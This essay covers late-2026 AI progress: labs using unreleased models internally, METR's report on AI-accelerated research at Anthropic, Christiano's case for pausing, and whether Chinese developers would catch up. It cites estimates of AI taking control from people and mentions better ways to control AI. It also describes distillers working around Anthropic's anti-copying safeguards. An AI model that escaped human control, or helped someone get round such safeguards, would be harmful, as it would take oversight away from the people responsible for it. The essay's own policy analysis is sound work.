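On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it hadn't released. The company's account of them, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, came with computer-checkable proofs for many of the results, and OpenAI warned that others could contain errors. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano said in a November lecture that AI had contributed to more mathematical advances in October than in the previous decade, and that many people found this extremely alarming.

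Mathematicians could read the proofs, but only OpenAI's staff could give the model new problems or test whether it was equally good at law or at breaking into computers. Publishing the proofs narrowed the public's perception gap in mathematics, but the gap probably kept growing in other fields.

Unlike the gap Christiano feared in 2023, this one doesn't hold back investment, because the company that decides how much to spend on the next model knows how good the unreleased one is and can show it to investors in private. Development can continue at full speed, so there is no delay to make up later. Only the public, and officials without special access, face a sudden change.

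Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, say that companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. They point out that the same delay conceals more progress when progress is faster. If a company holds each model back for three months and its progress doubles in speed, it will be hiding as much progress as it used to make in six months. It could gain a large advantage over everyone else in hacking or persuasion, and the public would have no way to notice.

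Keeping models unreleased can also hide a change in the speed of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, TheZvi argues that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models can explain the recent scores by a single jump with one model, Claude Mythos, and no lasting acceleration. That explanation fails once the internal models are included. Three of these, which Anthropic let outside researchers call Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October 2026. A careful forecaster who used every public test result would therefore have underestimated how fast Anthropic was moving. This mistake is more justified than most in the forecasting studies, because the necessary information was secret.

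### METR's report on Anthropic

The public learned about those models from METR, the organisation that ran the experiments on programmers' speed. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* came out on 5 November, after eleven weeks of studying internal data and interviewing staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considers the estimate very uncertain and thinks the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

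METR based the estimate partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident Anthropic hadn't achieved this by increasing its training compute more quickly. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, again with great uncertainty. If the pace has doubled and the 80% is right, then without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before.

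In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. The employees had answered quickly, and a company doesn't necessarily speed up twelvefold when each employee does, since people may still have to wait for experiments or for one another.

An overhang could explain some of the acceleration. METR noted that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling is a return to the normal rate. Anthropic's researchers may also have been learning to use models they'd had for some time, which would mean a use gap was closing inside the company. But a few months earlier they had reported only half as large a gain with Claude Mythos 5. If their answers are even roughly reliable, the models themselves were getting more useful. So the report fits AI speeding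 up AI research better than it fits the release of stored potential, and it gives no reason to expect a slowdown once that potential is used up. METR saw no obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, although it had changed its mind about this several times and wasn't confident.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's own researchers disagreed about some of the findings. The index also covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on other work.

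Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. The public therefore learned how fast Anthropic was moving but not how. That seems a sensible way to correct people's beliefs without helping competitors, provided the public trusts METR.

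### Christiano's case for slowing down now

Christiano took METR's findings as an important reason to expect faster progress. In the November 2026 interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers didn't slow down. In 2023 he had told Patel there was a 15% chance of extremely powerful AI by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. By 2026 he thought the risk of AI taking control from people within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if companies took no precautions that slowed them down.

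He wants the leading companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models' weights and their research secrets from theft. Once AI is rapidly improving itself, he fears it will be "very costly and painful for us to slow down". If a company stops at that point, thieves may steal its very powerful model and continue the work. He also doubts that companies and governments would notice problems in time. Christiano made a similar case that month in the Hinton Lectures, a series on AI safety. His host's introduction summarizes his proposal as slowing down now to make sure it is possible to slow down later.

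This is consistent with his 2023 view that time is worth most when people have nearly dangerous systems to study, because he believes they now have them. He also thought in 2023 that most of the benefits of slower progress would be lost later. On his old figures (*r* = 0.5, and a late year worth *w* = 2 early ones), a year of delay in 2023 gained nothing. A year of pause in 2026 is itself a late year, so it gains *w* − *rw*, or one early year.

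The overhang would also come mainly from accumulating chips, and no longer from ignorance of what AI can do. Developers who pause in 2026 know what their models can do, and investors have already committed hundreds of billions of dollars. For chips, the rates in the table above give an *r* between 0.14 and 0.6.

His two positions are still in some tension. If time becomes more valuable as danger gets closer, the best moment to pause may be later still. Suppose a year now is worth two early years, but a year just before superintelligence is worth four. With *r* at 0.5, a one-year pause now gains the equivalent of two early years and loses the same amount, so it has no net benefit. For this reason, *Pause For Thought* describes a "surgical pause" that starts just before AI becomes dangerous. Supporters of such a pause admit that nobody may recognise that moment. Christiano answers that the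 last months are valuable only if people can stop and use them, and that at present, for security reasons, they might not be able to.

His kind of pause might also end just as AI becomes able to do AI research, which is when spare chips are most dangerous. A pause of a year or two might still be worthwhile if developers used it to secure their data centres and find better ways to control AI, but Kokotajlo reasonably asks for a way to remove the spare chips.

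Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. The subtitle of his discussion with Kokotajlo gives one reason for waiting: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." This is closer to Christiano's 2023 argument than to his current view, because it assumes the public must see more powerful systems to understand the stakes. But people also learn from the systems they have, and Rodriguez points out that they could keep using and studying today's models if companies stopped building stronger ones. Researchers who now publish results about models that are a year out of date would have time to catch up. A pause that also kept finished models from the public would lose much of this advantage.

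Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower progress but rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" (essay of 30 November, quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and governments to use the time to negotiate with China. He thinks it will take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small.

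### Whether Chinese developers would catch up

If only one country pauses, other countries' progress accumulates during the pause, along with chips and methods. *Pause For Thought* suggests that if the United States is two years ahead of China, it could stop for just under two years and still finish first. A December 2026 ChinaTalk analysis puts the lead at only about six or seven months, based on the models each side has released. Its author would add about two months because American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do.

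The analysis also estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 or 14 months behind American ones if they couldn't learn from them. They can train on American models' answers (distillation), wait until training data gets cheaper, copy methods that have already worked, or steal secrets. IFP attributes about 6.5 months of progress to distillation alone. ChinaTalk compares the Chinese developers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader.

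If American companies slow down, the Chinese developers behind them lose some of the benefit of following. ChinaTalk therefore expects that limiting American companies' compute or their use of AI in research would remove much of their lead, but probably not all of it. By IFP's rate, if American companies gave up half their compute, their compute advantage would fall from 16 times to 8, and the resulting lead from 13 months to just under 10. Delaying model releases might not reduce the lead at all, because Chinese developers would have to wait too. If American companies held each model back for six more months and kept working on the next, their true lead could even grow.

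A complete stop would be riskier. Chinese developers could still study the last American models, but would then have to make their own discoveries. If this halved their speed, a seven-month lead would last 14 months and a nine-month lead 18. That might be long enough for Christiano's security improvements, but it is less than the many years Lifland thinks are necessary, which is why he considers an agreement with China essential.

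American companies have also started to make copying harder. Anthropic says its new safeguards may have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. Programming ability will be hard to protect, because customers can see which files a model edits and which tests it runs even if the company hides the model's reasoning. If the safeguards work, Chinese progress will depend more on Chinese chips and ideas, and a slowdown in America will slow it less. Stealing the weights of a leading model would eliminate most of America's lead at once, whatever rules American companies were following.
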